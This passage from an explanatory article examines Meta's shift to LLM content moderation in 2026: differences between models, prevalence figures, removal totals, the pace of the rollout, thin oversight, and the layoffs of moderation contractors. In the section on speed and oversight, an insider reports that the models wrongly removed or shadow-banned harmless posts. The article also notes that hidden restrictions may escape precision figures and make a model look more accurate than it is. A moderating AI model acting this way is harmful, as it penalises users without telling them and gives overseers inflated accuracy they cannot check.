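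Results for one model don't carry over to another, even when both are given the same written rules. In the Bluesky study, for example, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 differed greatly in precision. Engineers also adapt their instructions to the model they use, and GPT-5's results at Pinterest depended heavily on its prompt.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose Meta removes any post that a model rates at least 90% likely to be a violation. The old model rates 1,000 posts that high, and 920 of them are violations. The new model generally gives higher scores and rates 1,300 posts that high, of which 1,000 are violations. It catches more violations, but precision falls from 92% to 77% until someone adjusts the threshold.

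Two models with identical scores can treat users differently. If each classifies 940 of 1,000 posts correctly, they may disagree on as many as 120. A user whose posts stayed up under one model could have them removed under the next, even if Meta's rules and published precision hadn't changed.

Muse Spark may well be the better moderator. Meta says it tests every model before deployment, so it should have results for this one, but it hasn't published them.

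### What people saw in the first half of 2026

Prevalence reflects users' experience better than any test comparing AI with human reviewers. Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, with the exceptions below.

| Share of views | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | LLMs closed gaps in enforcement |
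| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | World events |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | World events |

The fall in nudity is the closest public evidence for the solicitation claim, because it concerns sexual content, Meta credits it to LLMs, and it comes from the live platform rather than an early test. Average precision on Facebook stayed at around 91%, so there is no sign that Meta achieved the fall by removing far more harmless posts overall, though precision for nudity alone could have changed.

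But nudity and solicitation fall under different rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes the nudity category as covering the display of nudity and sexual activity, and doesn't mention solicitation. The category includes a naked photo with no caption but not a clothed one captioned with a price and a phone number. The naked photo is also easier to recognise, so success at detecting nudity is little evidence of success at detecting veiled offers.

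Meta could have achieved a fall of this size with far less than a doubling of catches. If it had been removing 80% of nudity before anyone saw it, raising that to 86% would cut what people saw by 30%, with only 7.5% more caught. Part of the fall could also come from a change in measurement, since Meta had said it would start using AI to help estimate prevalence.

Instagram had no comparable fall. Meta listed the drop in nudity only for Facebook and hasn't explained why LLMs would have closed gaps on one app and not the other. Perhaps Facebook's older software had more gaps.

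Exposure to violent content, by contrast, rose. Meta describes the rise as 0.05%, meaning percentage points, which is a relative increase of about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram. World events are a reasonable explanation, because a war or an attack produces a surge of graphic footage, and both apps saw the same increase. But a change in enforcement across both apps could have produced the same pattern.

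Meta had explained the previous change differently, crediting adjustments to its detection technology when violent content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025. By mid-2026 the figure was slightly above its level before that drop. Events may have outweighed a real improvement, but Meta had named repetitive reviews of graphic content as work well suited to its new AI. It would help to know how much violent footage people posted in each period, and how much of it Meta caught before it spread.

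The lack of change elsewhere doesn't refute Meta's later averages. If people had caught a fifth of all the violations Meta found, replacing them all with an AI that found 10% more than they did would raise the total by only 2%. That increase could easily be too small to show up in prevalence figures rounded to a hundredth of a percentage point. But the figures would also look the same if LLMs were no better than the reviewers.

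### Meta's newest totals

Most of the figures Meta released in the autumn were counts of what it had removed. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of the year, with a proactive rate of more than 97%.

According to MediaPost's *Meta* (2026), the company said in October that it had also trained an LLM to detect "seemingly benign" ads that it strongly suspects of secretly leading people to illegal content or harmful activity. Honest advertisers' ads look benign too, so the model could flag them by mistake.

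On 4 December Meta (2026) announced that over three months it had worked with law enforcement to remove more than 1.8 million accounts it suspected of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to share someone's intimate images. The total doesn't show how many of those suspicions were right, how many offenders Meta missed, or whether AI was better than people at finding them.

### Speed, oversight and cost

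In March, Meta said it would deploy the new systems over the next few years. It described the rollout as phased and careful, and wrote that it was "taking our time". Fourteen weeks later, the Financial Times reported the figure of one half and said that Meta had sped up its plans. According to Heise online's summary, Meta aims to largely automate moderation by the end of 2026.

This is much faster than most readers of the March announcement would have expected. Meta may still have kept its promise, since the half may include work that LLMs had been doing since 2025, and some systems may have passed their tests quickly. But Meta has never published which kinds of violation AI has met its conditions for, so outsiders can't tell whether the test results determined how fast it expanded AI review.

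Some employees thought the rollout was too fast. One insider told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless content or "shadow-banned" it, which means making a post harder to find without telling its author. The insider also considered the oversight too thin for that pace. Heise online also reports a complaint that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

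Anonymous complaints don't show how often the models are wrong, and people whose colleagues may lose their jobs have reasons to be critical. But the complaint about shadow-banning matters because Meta's precision figure may not count such restrictions, and authors who never notice them won't appeal. A model that hid doubtful posts instead of deleting them could therefore look more accurate than it was.

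People usually handle appeals, according to the Chinese summary, and heise online reports that Meta trained its LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. As LLMs take over the first review, appeals will supply a growing share of the new human judgements for training. Most appeals probably concern posts that Meta removed, so these judgements can help a model avoid wrongful removals but are much less useful for finding the violations it left up.

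The Financial Times' sources said the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year and would help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to the 13% and 10% figures. Meta may want both the savings and better moderation, and the savings would be attractive even if the AI were only as good as the reviewers.

The estimate of "billions" in savings seems high if it refers to reviewers alone. Meta has reported about 15,000 reviewers, so even if all of them left, saving $2 billion would require saving more than $130,000 per reviewer. The estimate probably includes other costs, or other work that Meta hopes to automate.

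### What happened to the contractors

Contractors were the first affected. Meta is letting some moderation contracts expire, according to heise online, and The Decoder reports that layoffs have begun, mostly among outside workers. Neither gives a total. Most of the other large job losses in the news have different causes or came too early to be included.

The largest layoff was in Barcelona. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that Telus, a Canadian contractor, laid off 2,062 people there in 2025 because its contract with Meta had ended. This was before Meta announced the new systems. In September 2026, a small union asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it blames on retaliation rather than AI. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

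More than 1,000 annotators in Kenya, who labeled data for training AI, lost their jobs when Meta ended a contract in February 2026, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). That was a month before the March announcement.

*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes job losses that fit the timing better. In August, it reported layoffs affecting hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain as the two companies turned to AI. But the companies were also moving some of the work elsewhere, so some of these jobs have gone to other people.

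Meta also announced in spring that it would lay off about a tenth of its own workforce and move thousands of people into AI departments. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta had considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%, but cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. Those agents weren't the models that judge posts, so their shortfall is weak evidence about moderation. But Meta could cancel those layoffs because the employees were still there, whereas a contractor that has closed its office can't quickly send back a team of experienced reviewers.
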